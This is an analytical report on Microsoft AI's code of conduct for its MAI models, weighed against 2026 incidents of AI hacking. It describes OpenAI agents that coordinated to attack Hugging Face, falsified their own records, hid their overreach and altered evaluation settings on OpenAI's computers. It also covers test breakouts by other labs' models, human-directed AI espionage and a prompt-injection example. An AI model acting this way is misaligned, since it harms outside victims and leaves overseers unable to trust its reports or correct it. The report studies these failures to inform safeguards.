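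The agents also tried to falsify their records. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent had succeeded in making parts of the record misstate what it had done. All the falsification they found was on a small scale, so it is unlikely to change the overall account. But developers rely on these records to find out what agents have been doing, and this was an early and partly successful attempt to corrupt them.

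The investigation focused on the agents' behaviour, so its numbers measure the size of the attack but little of the damage to Hugging Face. It also does not establish how well OpenAI was monitoring its agents. OpenAI disclosed the attack in the week of 20 July, about ten days after it began. The message board had been in use for more than two days before the attack, which should have been enough time for a company monitoring its agents closely to intervene.

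### The intrusion into OpenAI's own computers

A second break-in followed on 19 July. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI had described the intrusion at the Black Hat security conference in August, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine it, so the details come only from the company.

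This case involved five agents rather than 700, but it is more serious in one respect. A developer uses its research computers to test its models and decide whether they are safe to release. If a model can change the settings of its own evaluation, the developer may no longer get accurate test results, whereas even a large attack on an outside company doesn't affect those tests.

OpenAI, like Suleyman, called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The investigators' description of their remit gives this allegation some support. OpenAI asked them to look at activity from 26 June onwards because there had been precursors to the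 attack, and its Black Hat presentation covered earlier incidents during training. But foreseeability depends on what OpenAI knew at the time, and it would have a better defence if it discovered the precursors only after the attack than if it saw them in June and carried on.

### Break-ins by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Between 30 July and 9 September, it disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where programmers outside the test might have downloaded it.

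In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It reached this judgment even after considering that these might be honest mistakes, since human error had let the models out and a model that believes it is in a simulation has no reason to think it is harming anyone. Anthropic's judgment is somewhat more credible because a company has a strong incentive to blame a configuration error instead of its model.

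Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which exclude a separate one that UK government testers reported. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, recognised that they were exceeding their tasks and worked hard to hide it. The difference matters because better isolation and clearer instructions might prevent most incidents like Anthropic's, but would do less to stop agents that deliberately look for ways around their isolation.

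Meta and Google have had similar cases. In August 2026, CNN reported that Meta had confirmed an intrusion (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, the *Indian Express* reported that Google had confirmed one too (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. METR wanted companies to log these incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated for their underlying causes, ideally by outsiders.

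Four leading developers were affected, so it is hard to blame the problem on carelessness at one company. But the cases Anthropic, Meta and Google reported were much smaller than the Hugging Face attack. They involved individual models breaking out of tests, not hundreds of agents organising themselves. The evidence shows only one large, coordinated hack by AI agents, unless we also count the five agents on OpenAI's computers or attacks that people directed.

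All of these break-ins happened during testing, and most or all of the tests concerned hacking, so the agents already had a reason to look for weaknesses in computer systems that a model drafting emails wouldn't have. The incidents therefore can't show how often ordinary agents would break into systems, and the rate is surely much lower. But developers should have the most control during a test, since they choose the task, the tools and the network. They control much less of this once customers run agents on their own systems.

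### Hacking that people direct

In the other kind of AI hacking, a person picks the victim and uses agents to carry out the attack. The best-known case became public in November 2025, when Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and traced it to a group that it judged, with high confidence, to be working for the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

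Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion. This figure attracted a lot of attention, but it measures labour, not who was in charge. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and the campaign would have ended if they had given up.

Some security researchers doubted that the campaign was as new as Anthropic suggested, Dan Goodin reported in *Ars Technica* (*Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, 2025). They pointed to the small number of successes and compared the AI's contribution with that of automated hacking tools in use for decades. Others complained that Anthropic had not published the technical details defenders needed to check its account. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details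 that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. The percentage is therefore best treated as one company's rough estimate. There is much less doubt that the campaign happened, since Anthropic could see what the attackers asked its model to do.

Criminals were already using AI for hacking by August 2025, when Anthropic reported a data-extortion operation that had used Claude against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. Its ransom demands sometimes exceeded $500,000. Amazon's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a larger campaign early that year, in which a Russian-speaking attacker used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks. Amazon judged that the attacker had limited skill and tended to abandon well-defended targets for easier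 ones. At least in that case, AI seems to have increased the quantity of attacks more than their quality.

In its April article, Microsoft wrote that people typically ran the attacks. By late July, its head of security, Hayete Gallot, was describing a constant stream of autonomous AI attacks on customers, according to 凤凰网科技. Models had become much better at hacking between those dates, so the danger itself may have changed. But Gallot was speaking at the launch of a security product, and a person may still have started an "autonomous" attack, so the remark isn't good evidence that agents were choosing their own victims.

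### Why it matters who chose the target

The difference between the two kinds of hacking matters a lot to anyone trying to prevent the next attack, or to a company writing rules for its models. A victim may see little difference, because in both cases software searches for weaknesses and the victim has to shut it out.

When people direct a model to hack, the problem is the user's intentions. The developer can train the model to refuse and can find and close suspicious accounts, and the police can sometimes arrest someone. An unsanctioned attack by agents may involve no criminal. OpenAI's staff did not want their agents to attack Hugging Face, and closing the user's account would have achieved nothing because the user was OpenAI. For these attacks, the developer has to make agents that stay within their task or build environments that contain them when they don't.

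Progress on one problem may not help with the other. A perfectly obedient model would never have attacked Hugging Face on its own initiative, but it would be very useful to a spy. A model that refused every request to hack might still break into a system if it had learned in training to finish tasks by any means and breaking in helped.

The two kinds overlap. In ExploitGym, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking and had asked them to attack only the programs in the benchmark, but they chose a target they weren't permitted to attack. Similarly, an agent that a criminal sends against one company might spread to others the criminal never intended to attack, which would be both misuse and a loss of control.

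Among the incidents that were public when Microsoft released the code, the espionage and extortion cases are reasons to worry about what people will do with AI. They would be just as alarming if every model obeyed its instructions perfectly. The July attack and the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models support the worry Suleyman expressed in September, that people may fail to control the systems they build. The evidence for this second worry is newer and comes from fewer cases, but nearly all of it was admitted by the developers, who had little reason to exaggerate.

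### What newer models can do

Models have become much better at hacking since the code came out. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, maintains simulated company networks called cyber ranges. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy without human help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had hardened the network and not planted a way in, and both models did original security research to succeed.

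The rise has been fast. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network only in April. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July attack, never beat the harder network. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were therefore probably much less capable than the models OpenAI had by the end of the year, though the institute did not test the internal model that was also involved. A similar group of agents running GPT-6.2 Astra could threaten better-defended targets.

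The test was easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. An alert security team might well have caught the models. Even so, the institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity.

When people direct the hacking, better and cheaper models are dangerous immediately, because some people already want to use them. At $168 an attempt, money would no longer be much of an obstacle for a criminal who could get a model with its safeguards off. The danger of unsanctioned attacks also depends on whether the newer models are as likely as the July agents to go beyond their tasks. The institute's test can't settle that, because the institute told the models to break in. In October, Microsoft responded to the same concern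 by announcing tools that can block risky agents or shut them down (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*).

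## How does the code fit Suleyman's plan for "humanist superintelligence"?

On 6 November 2025, about eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Microsoft AI formed a Superintelligence Team led by Suleyman. He was already promising AI that people could always control, and his essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* explained what the team meant to build. The code turns part of that essay into rules for models. The essay also says that very capable AI should mostly stay within one field, but none of the rules that journalists have reported include this idea.

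### The plan of November 2025

In the essay, Suleyman described humanist superintelligence as systems designed for particular problems, mostly within a single domain, with limits on how far they could act alone. He contrasted them with an "unbounded and unlimited entity" with a high degree of autonomy.

Suleyman thought an unbounded system would be dangerous because it would have learned how to learn, and so would probably keep improving. Its developers would have to contain it, meaning secure and control it, and align it, which he described as making it "care" enough about humans not to harm them. They could never finish either job, because the system would keep changing. Every other laboratory, start-up and government would have to contain and align its own systems too. Suleyman wrote that he had met no developer, safety researcher or policy expert with a reassuring answer on how to guarantee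 safety.

Suleyman proposed narrower systems to address the problem. Software that only diagnoses disease doesn't need to manage money or design its own successor, so it has fewer ways to cause trouble, and doctors can compare its answers with what later happened to the patients. He claimed only that such systems pose "less severe" problems of alignment and containment. In the Project Syndicate version, he added that AI must "forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity".

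He also rejected the idea of a race to AGI, along with predictions of either "boom" or "doom". He wrote that avoiding harm should come first and accelerating second.

The essay describes three favoured uses. The first is a cheap AI companion for everyone who wants one, which would help people learn and get things done, and push back when that was in their interest. The second is medical superintelligence, which Suleyman expected within a few years and which would make expert-level diagnosis available everywhere. The third is clean energy. He predicted cheap and abundant renewable generation and storage before 2040, with AI helping to design materials and batteries and perhaps to make fusion power work.

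The companion fits the plan badly. A system that tutors children, organises a household and acts as a sounding board for any personal problem could still have limited autonomy, but it wouldn't be domain-specific in any ordinary sense.

Medicine looks like a much better example. Suleyman reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had solved 85% of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as challenges, whereas doctors solved about 20%. The doctors had to work without colleagues or reference material, which makes the comparison somewhat favorable to the software. More importantly for Suleyman's argument, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) reports that MAI-DxO got its best result by directing o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The system was narrow only in how Microsoft used that model. This is still a safeguard, since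 a model that can access only a patient's file can't do much else. But someone can remove the restriction in an afternoon, and the underlying model will be as capable as before.

### The changed agreement with OpenAI

Microsoft could not have started this work much sooner. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, reported that the company's deal with OpenAI had clearly limited what Suleyman could do after he joined in March 2024. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models but had agreed not to pursue AGI by itself.

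Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms on 28 October 2025. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and kept its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and a stake of roughly 27% in the company. Nine days later it launched a Superintelligence Team. According to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), Microsoft AI's chief scientist Karén Simonyan and other senior researchers would shift their attention to the new project. Axios saw the launch as a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up in an expensive and crowded race, a description Suleyman rejected.

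The new contract very probably explains the timing of the announcement. But Suleyman had already written a book about containing powerful technologies, *The Coming Wave* (2023, with Michael Bhaskar), before he worked for Microsoft. The contract more likely gave him a reason to turn a worry about control he had held for years into a company strategy than led him to make that worry up.

Microsoft is also not fully independent of OpenAI. It competes with OpenAI, but it also sells OpenAI's models to its customers and gains when OpenAI's value rises. If Suleyman's team stopped work, Microsoft would still sell very capable general models that its code doesn't cover.

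### The models of June 2026

At its Build conference in June 2026, seven months after the essay, Microsoft announced the seven new MAI models for images, voice, transcription, programming and reasoning. According to TechRadar, Suleyman told the audience that people need "an AI that places humanity first" and that this philosophy "shapes everything that we do".

These products are useful, and some could become parts of a medical system or a companion. But together they look much more like what any large AI company sells to businesses than like the beginnings of the three projects in the essay. Although seven months is too short a time to expect fusion power, a reader would have trouble guessing from the list of models alone that their maker had a special theory of superintelligence.

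Calling the programming model domain-specific gives little reassurance. Unlike a model that reads X-rays, a model that is excellent at programming can build tools for nearly any other purpose, including breaking into computers.

### What the code adds

Suleyman's essay gives outsiders almost no way to check whether a model is humanist. He wrote that such AI would be on "humanity's team" and keep people "in the driving seat", goals that every AI company would endorse. The code is a clear improvement because it describes conduct that can be tested. For example, a tester can give a model a long task, order it to stop halfway and see whether it does.

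Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей*, a Ukrainian report on the code, gives the most detailed version of the rule on control. MAI models may not use deception, collusion, self-reinforcement, adaptation or any other mechanism to escape human control so that authorised people or systems can no longer reliably direct them, change them or switch them off. In the essay, Suleyman had asked only for a "subordinate, controllable AI". The code lists ways a model might stop being one, and specifies that authorised people must keep control, not just any user.

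Other parts of the code also resemble the essay in both wording and ideas. One of the essay's headings is "Humans matter more than AI", and the code starts from the same premise. The code calls controlling superintelligence one of the greatest challenges in history. According to Сизов, Microsoft then adds that it must therefore be completely clear about why it is inventing these systems and how it intends to govern them. In the essay, Suleyman had complained that people spend too much time debating capabilities and dates and too little asking what the technology is for.

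Some of the essay's language survives in the code but is not much more exact. Сизов lists supporting people instead of replacing them among the code's general principles, and the essay has a similar promise that AI will support human roles. It is hard to see what a model should do to follow this principle. If an insurer has an MAI model process claims and then dismisses half its claims staff, the model has done ordinary paperwork and the insurer has made the decision to dismiss people. Suleyman has also predicted that AI will soon fully automate most tasks done at a computer, so he presumably doesn't expect his own models to refuse such work.

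The code seems to leave out the idea of narrow systems. The reported rules limit what a model may do, but none limits how general or capable it may become. A model could follow all of them and still be the kind of broadly capable system Suleyman wanted to avoid in 2025.

The omission matters because a system's narrowness limits the damage it can do, even if it turns out to have bad goals. Rules of conduct that a model learns in training don't give this protection, because the training itself may have gone wrong. Microsoft has other safeguards, such as classifiers and monitoring, but a general model is harder to guard against because it can do many kinds of harm.

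Microsoft may have had a good reason to put less emphasis on narrow models. General models have often beaten specialised ones at specialised tasks, and o3's role in MAI-DxO is one example. A company that insisted on narrow models might therefore have worse ones. If that is the reason, Microsoft should say so, because Suleyman presented narrowness as a large part of what made his version of superintelligence safer.

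### Warning about superintelligence while building it

Suleyman's position sounds contradictory because he has said that nobody knows how to guarantee control of a superintelligence, yet he leads a team named for building one. He wrote that he wanted the team to be the best place in the world to research and build AI, "bar none". In a shorter announcement on the same day, *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (Suleyman, 2025), he said he wanted Microsoft AI to be both the best organisation at building AI and the most grounded in making a tangible difference.

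Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman said in the interview that accelerating no matter what "would just be a crazy suicide mission", but that Microsoft had to find a way to deliver the benefits of humanist superintelligence while accelerating the technology. In December 2025 he went further and told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape human control.

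It is consistent to build something dangerous while worrying about the danger, as nuclear reactor designers do and should. But reactor designers can explain in some detail how they prevent a meltdown, and Suleyman's point was that no one can yet give a similar explanation for superintelligence. His position therefore also depends on Microsoft being able to tell, while it is building a system, when the system is getting too hard to control, and on Microsoft then stopping, even with billions of dollars already spent and competitors still going.

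The essay gives little help with either. Suleyman asked how sure people could be that they wouldn't lose control, and who should make that assessment, but he left both questions open. The code requires a model to accept shutdown, but no reported rule specifies what test result would make Microsoft stop training a more capable model. Such a rule would govern the company's own conduct, and perhaps it belongs in a different Microsoft document. Without one, it is hard to hold anyone to the promise made to Bloomberg.

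Many developers also argue that superintelligence is coming anyway, so careful people should build it. Suleyman relied on this argument less than others have, but he did describe a collective action problem in which less safe versions might develop faster and operate more freely. The argument would be strongest if Microsoft's team had replaced a more reckless one, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all still building, so Microsoft has added another competitor. It may make up for that if it shows the others that customers will pay for controllable models, or if its researchers find methods that everyone can use. It could also speed up the race, and there isn't enough evidence yet to say which effect is larger.

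Microsoft has also given up little so far by promising to put control ahead of maximum capability, because its models are behind the leaders. On the web page for Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), the company advertises MAI-Thinking-1 for its "competitive reasoning" at a "mid-weight price", which suggests that it isn't the most capable model in the world. The promise will be harder to keep if Microsoft catches up and finds, for instance, that a model reasons better when it stops using language people can read, because the code would then require Microsoft to choose the weaker model.

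### "Humanist" as a sales position

Critics say Microsoft uses the word "humanist" because it helps sell AI. Gizmodo called "humanist superintelligence" a slogan Microsoft has tried to position itself with, and in the same article's headline accused the company of exploiting legal fears to sell its new model. Suleyman had advertised MAI-Thinking-1 as trained on "clean and commercially licensed data", which gives businesses that fear copyright lawsuits a reason to prefer it.

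Some of the best evidence for this reading comes from Suleyman. He told The Verge that superintelligence is really about whether models are "capable of delivering product value for the millions of enterprises" that depend on Microsoft, as Data Phoenix reported in an article on three MAI models for business. In the essay, he used the word for AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks. A transcription service can deliver good value without raising the worry he expressed there about humanity's place at "the top of the food chain".

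Microsoft AI's home page mixes the two meanings in the same way. Under the headline "Humanist Superintelligence" it has testimonials from customers. A creative director at the advertising group WPP praises an image model for rendering text accurately, and the dairy company Land O'Lakes is pleased with a customised model. Microsoft also uses the word "humanist" in the name of a magazine, The Humanist Review. The magazine's *On the Eve of Abundance* (November 2026) presents a conversation between Suleyman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari about a future of vastly greater intelligence.

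The code helps Microsoft distinguish its models from those of its former main supplier. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) notes that the company has positioned MAI models as an alternative to the OpenAI technology it relied on for years. The best-known case of AI agents escaping control involved OpenAI's agents, and two months later Microsoft published rules that forbid its own models from escaping control, so buyers can compare the two companies without Microsoft prompting them.

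According to the same report, Microsoft tied the timing of the code partly to recent large, coordinated hacking campaigns that used AI agents, which it treated as a sign that the industry must not delay. It did not mention the Hugging Face attack. Microsoft therefore gave hacking as a reason in its own name, not only through Suleyman's interviews, but its description fits criminals and spies who use agents at least as well as it fits agents that attack without permission. If the code were mainly an advertisement against OpenAI, it would be odd to leave out the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's worst failure, though Microsoft also had a stake in OpenAI to protect.

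A commercial motive doesn't make the rules worse, and it can help, because a company that has sold its models as controllable will lose customers if one ignores a shutdown order. Most businesses want an agent that stays within its task, so Microsoft's interests mostly match the public's on the code's central rules.

Microsoft's humanist aims and its commercial interests don't always align. People may prefer an AI companion that flatters them and keeps them talking to one that pushes back in their best interests. A bank may want an agent that finishes a job overnight, even where a more cautious agent would stop to check with someone. These cases are worth watching because the humanist choice would cost Microsoft money, and the company can't resolve them just by citing its philosophy.

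### MAI-Cyber-1-Flash

The clearest test of the commercial criticism came in late July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In the same week, Microsoft both warned people about hacking by AI and launched MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a cybersecurity model it was selling as a defence.

Its executives replied that attackers already have such models. On this view, a company that kept its security model to itself would leave hospitals and banks with weaker tools against AI attacks, without hindering the attackers.

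The reply is good, though incomplete. Spies and criminals had used commercial AI against dozens of organisations by then, and a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it before anyone exploits it. A company can profit from a threat and still sell a useful defence against it. Microsoft also runs software that much of the world depends on, so it would need tools like this even if it never sold them.

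Even if attackers already have such models, theirs may not be as good, as cheap or as easy to use. Whether a new security model helps them depends on how it compares with what they can already get and on how carefully Microsoft chooses its customers. Timing also matters, because a large company may take weeks to install a fix on every machine, and a criminal needs only one machine without the fix.

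The reply also has the same form as the argument for a race, which Suleyman said he rejected. If it is right to build a powerful model because others already have one, the same reasoning would justify building nearly anything a competitor has built. Defence is a better justification than most, since a defender's tool can prevent harm directly. But someone who accepts the reply for security software still needs a reason not to apply it to other kinds of AI.

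MAI-Cyber-1-Flash also challenges the idea that narrow systems are safer. It is domain-specific, as Suleyman wanted, but its domain is one of the most dangerous he could have chosen, because the weaknesses it finds for defenders are the same ones attackers want. Its safety depends heavily on the distinction Kovacs reports in the code between defensive research and the ability to attack. Restricting the model to computer security does nothing to keep its work defensive.

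The executives' answer applies to hacking that people direct, but much less to Suleyman's fear that a company may lose control of its own agents. A security model might usefully detect stray agents on a customer's network, but OpenAI had plenty of models that were good at security when its agents got loose. It needed agents that stayed within their task and people who noticed quickly when they didn't. The launch shows that Microsoft makes money from the danger it describes, but that doesn't mean the danger is exaggerated. The July attack on another organization had already happened.

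### Whether companies should slow down

Suleyman wrote that less safe systems can develop faster. If so, a careful company has reason to want an agreement with its competitors. He wrote in 2025 that solving the problem would take coordination across companies and governments. By September 2026 he had settled on disclosing models' capabilities to third parties. He told Herrera that the heads of the laboratories had discussed safety and the pace of development for years.

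Disclosure has practical advantages. A company can start disclosing without waiting for its rivals. Reporting test results to an independent body is less likely to break antitrust law than agreeing with competitors to hold back products. Governments can hardly decide whether a model is too dangerous to release if they don't know what it can do.

However, it would have done little about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking ability when the agents attacked. Outsiders could have read a full and honest report of the scores and learned nothing about the message board, the effort to deceive the scorer or the two days in which the company failed to step in. Somebody independent would have had to be inside the company looking at its records to learn about those.

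Amodei's promise to embed evaluators at Anthropic goes further on this point. The practical obstacles that Suleyman raised, such as finding a neutral evaluator, are real, but they are a better reason to start small than to wait. The outside investigators at OpenAI worked under obviously flawed terms and still produced the best account anyone has of what the agents did. One company can choose an evaluator and a date by itself, as Amodei proposed to do. Nadella was warmer about the idea than Suleyman. In a post that Сизов reports, he welcomed embedded evaluators and wider efforts to create mechanisms for putting this into practice. In these remarks, neither he nor Suleyman promised to let evaluators into Microsoft.

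In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws to support the common standards he had called for. The laws would require risk assessments and outside testing, and put evaluators inside laboratories. Amodei opposes a general pause and, like Suleyman, wants to keep building AI and wants outsiders to know more about it. Unlike Suleyman, he would also let the government block risky training.

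Each position suits the company behind it. Anthropic is among the leaders, and strict rules that are expensive to follow could make it harder for others to catch up. Microsoft is trying to catch up, and disclosure would give it and everyone else more information about the leaders' models without holding anyone back. Still, Amodei offered to accept a burden immediately, whatever his competitors did, so his proposal is the more convincing sign of intent.

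Suleyman's dismissal of Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction is relevant to this disagreement, and it has some merit. Nobody can calculate such a number from past cases, because there are none, and an engineer can't learn what to fix from a single figure. Two people can also agree on rules for shutdown even if one puts the risk at 1% and the other at 20%.

They would probably disagree about how fast to go. A six-month delay to medical progress is hard to justify if the chance of extinction is one in a million, but a delay of several years might be easy to justify if the chance is one in ten. Anyone who decides to keep building has made some judgement of this kind, even if they haven't put a number on it. Suleyman has said that nobody can guarantee safety and has compared unlimited acceleration to suicide, which implies that the danger isn't negligible. He doesn't have to adopt Hubinger's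 figure, but by calling it unhelpful he avoids saying how much risk he thinks Microsoft may take on other people's behalf.

### AI that improves AI

The pace would be hardest to control if AI systems did most of the work of making better ones. Suleyman's essay mainly warns about this possibility. He feared a system that can "continuously improve itself", and in the Project Syndicate article he rejected building something that could "endlessly improve and run away with itself".

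The code deals with only part of this. Сизов reports a rule that an MAI model may not use self-reinforcing mechanisms to escape human control. The rule would clearly forbid a model from secretly rewriting its own training so that nobody could switch it off. It doesn't seem to forbid Microsoft's engineers from using one MAI model to write the software, design the experiments and grade the answers that produce the next model. Everyone involved would be authorised, and a person could stop the process at each step.

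People could lose effective control that way without any model breaking a rule. If each generation of models does more of the research, and does it faster, engineers will approve changes they understand less and less. They could still shut a model down, but they might not know when to. Amodei's November proposal addresses this with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one, so that people have time to examine it. Such a rule has to bind the company, because the company, not the model, chooses the schedule.

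## Which of the code's rules answer which of the two worries?

Most of the code's rules on human control address both worries. A model that accepts a shutdown order is safer whether it is a future superintelligence or a present-day agent that has broken into someone else's network. Other rules, such as limits on what agents may access, mostly concern today's agents. The ban on cyberattacks is the main rule against people using AI to hack, which the shutdown rules do little to prevent.

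Microsoft's wording suggests that its worry about hacking is mainly about agents that attack without permission. Its statement on the recent hacking campaigns, quoted in Woollacott (2026), *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, calls them "safety incidents", a phrase AI companies tend to use when their own systems misbehave. Microsoft therefore probably had the Hugging Face attack in mind, though the statement could also cover criminals who use agents.

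The press reports give Microsoft's reasons for very few individual rules, so the matches below are inferences from what each rule would do.

| Rule for MAI models | Superhuman AI | Agents that attack without permission | People who hack with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never resist correction or shutdown | Yes | Yes | No |
| Follow the chain of command | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Communicate understandably and hide nothing from auditors | Yes | Yes | No |
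| Count a breach as failure even if the task succeeds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Set no new goals and take no extra permissions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stop at an agreed point and use minimum access | Partly | Yes | No |
| Neither carry out nor assist cyberattacks | Partly | Yes | Yes |

### Correction and shutdown

MAI models must never resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown, according to Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, an analysis for companies that buy AI. This rule matters most for a system that plans better than the people in charge of it. Nearly any goal gives such a system a reason to stay switched on, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated this in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. So developers can't assume that a very capable model will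 accept shutdown just because nobody taught it to object.

Today's agents pose a more ordinary danger. An agent might keep going because stopping would leave its job unfinished, and work around an interruption as it would any other obstacle. The rule forbids this, but it helps only after someone has noticed the problem and ordered the agent to stop.

Hennis describes another rule that could help when nobody is watching. An agent working on its own must have an agreed stopping condition, such as a time limit or a finished piece of work, and once it meets that condition it may not continue or restart without new authorisation. It should stop even if the person in charge forgets about it. This is mainly a rule for the present, because companies already leave agents running overnight, and a superintelligence could do a great deal of harm before it reached any stopping point.

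### Who may give orders

The chain of command puts the code first, then the operator's policies, then the user's instructions. An operator is an organisation or person that builds a product on an MAI model. *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that operators and users can customise how a model behaves but cannot override two groups of rules: the Absolute Constraints and the Human Control Requirements. The Absolute Constraints ban serious harm, such as help with chemical or nuclear weapons.

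Any promise of human control has to specify which humans are in control. If a superintelligence accepted correction from anyone, the first person to reach it would control it, so the order of authority matters as much for future systems as the shutdown rule.

The chain also deals with prompt injection, a kind of hacking that already happens, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, an agent asked to summarise a folder of invoices might find a line in one of them telling it to send the whole folder to a stranger. Under the code, according to Hennis, tool outputs, files, web pages and exchanges with other AI systems carry no authority by default, so the agent should treat the line as part of the document and not follow it. This protects against people who hijack somebody else's agent, but not against criminals who run their own.

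The rule's mention of other AI systems is especially relevant to the July attack, because many of OpenAI's agents took on work that other agents had assigned. Under this rule, an assignment from another agent is just information. The rule doesn't stop an agent from deciding that the other agent's plan is good, so the code also needs its separate limits on goals and permissions.

Gibson reports that any sub-agent to which an MAI model delegates work must keep to safety limits at least as strict as the model's and must honour shutdown instructions. Otherwise, a model could hand a forbidden job to a sub-agent. But the July agents were equals, and nobody had delegated the attack to them. Microsoft seems to regard this part of the code as unfinished, since one of its consultation questions, according to Pogorelec, is how the framework should deal with systems of many agents.

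### Reasoning and records that people can follow

Reuters reports that MAI models must communicate in ways people can understand. According to Hennis, they must also keep records of their actions, called action traces, that are clear enough to follow, and hide nothing from human auditors.

A very capable model will produce work that people can't easily check by redoing it. A bank's engineers might not be able to design a better trading system than the model's, but they could still follow an explanation of it and notice if the system broke the law. If models came to reason in a shorthand that people couldn't read, the engineers would lose that check.

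The ban on hiding things applies more directly to present agents. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records in July, and an MAI model that did the same would break the code even if its task were harmless. The two requirements have to work together because a model can lie in clear English, and the company also has to read the records for them to be useful.

### Counting a breach as failure

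Reuters describes any violation of the code as a failure, but in Hennis's slightly weaker version, a model fails its task if success would "meaningfully violate" the code. The word "meaningfully" presumably excuses trivial breaches, such as an unclear sentence in a progress report. It also leaves room for a model to treat a breach as trivial in order to complete its task.

Developers train agents largely by rewarding finished tasks. If a grader checks only the result, the model gets the same reward for stealing a solution as for finding one honestly, and stealing may be easier. Under the code's principle, a stolen solution would get no reward.

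That removes the reward for cheating, but it may not be enough when a task is impossible, as some of OpenAI's tasks were. If cheating and giving up both count as failure, a model loses nothing by trying to cheat and might gain if nobody notices. To prevent this, Microsoft would have to grade an honest "this can't be done" above a hidden breach. The principle as reported allows this grading but doesn't require it.

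The same principle matters for superhuman systems because a better planner can find more forbidden ways to finish a job. A weak model that would otherwise steal an answer may lack the skill to do it.

### Goals, permissions and capability

MAI models may not set new goals for themselves or expand the permissions and scope they have been given. Gibson describes the same limit as a duty to stay strictly within the bounds the operator requested. OpenAI's agents went beyond this kind of limit when they attacked Hugging Face.

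The ban on taking extra permissions also serves to keep a superintelligence from gradually becoming too hard to stop. Money, computing power and passwords are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with a badly chosen goal would have reason to collect them. Without ever refusing an order, it could gain a little more access each week until people depended on it or could no longer find all its copies. The ban on resisting shutdown wouldn't apply until it was too late, but the ban on taking extra permissions would apply from the first week.

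Two narrower rules that Hennis describes are clearly meant for agents working on real computers. A model with system-level access should use the minimum privilege, meaning the least access that will do the job. It should also tell people before it carries out "durable operations", which are changes that last. Security engineers have applied the first idea to ordinary software for decades, and an operator can enforce it without trusting the model. An agent without a password for the payroll database can't easily damage it, whatever the agent has learned in training.

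The ban on escaping human control through deception, collusion or self-reinforcement answers both worries. The part about self-reinforcement concerns future models that could strengthen themselves. Collusion and deception have already happened, as the July message board showed.

One commitment in the code applies to Microsoft instead of its models: Microsoft AI says it would compromise on "ultimate generality, autonomy, or capability" to keep its systems safe and under control. This answers the worry about superhuman AI more directly than any rule of conduct, and it keeps a little of Suleyman's 2025 idea of narrower systems. But it is a statement of priorities, with no reported threshold for when Microsoft would make that compromise.

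### Defence and attack

The ban on cyberattacks is one of the Absolute Constraints, so no customer can switch it off. Gibson reports that it covers carrying out an attack and assisting one, so it applies whether a criminal asks an MAI model for help or the model attacks someone without being asked. The ban is also somewhat relevant to the worry about superhuman AI, because a system trying to escape human control would probably need to break into computers.

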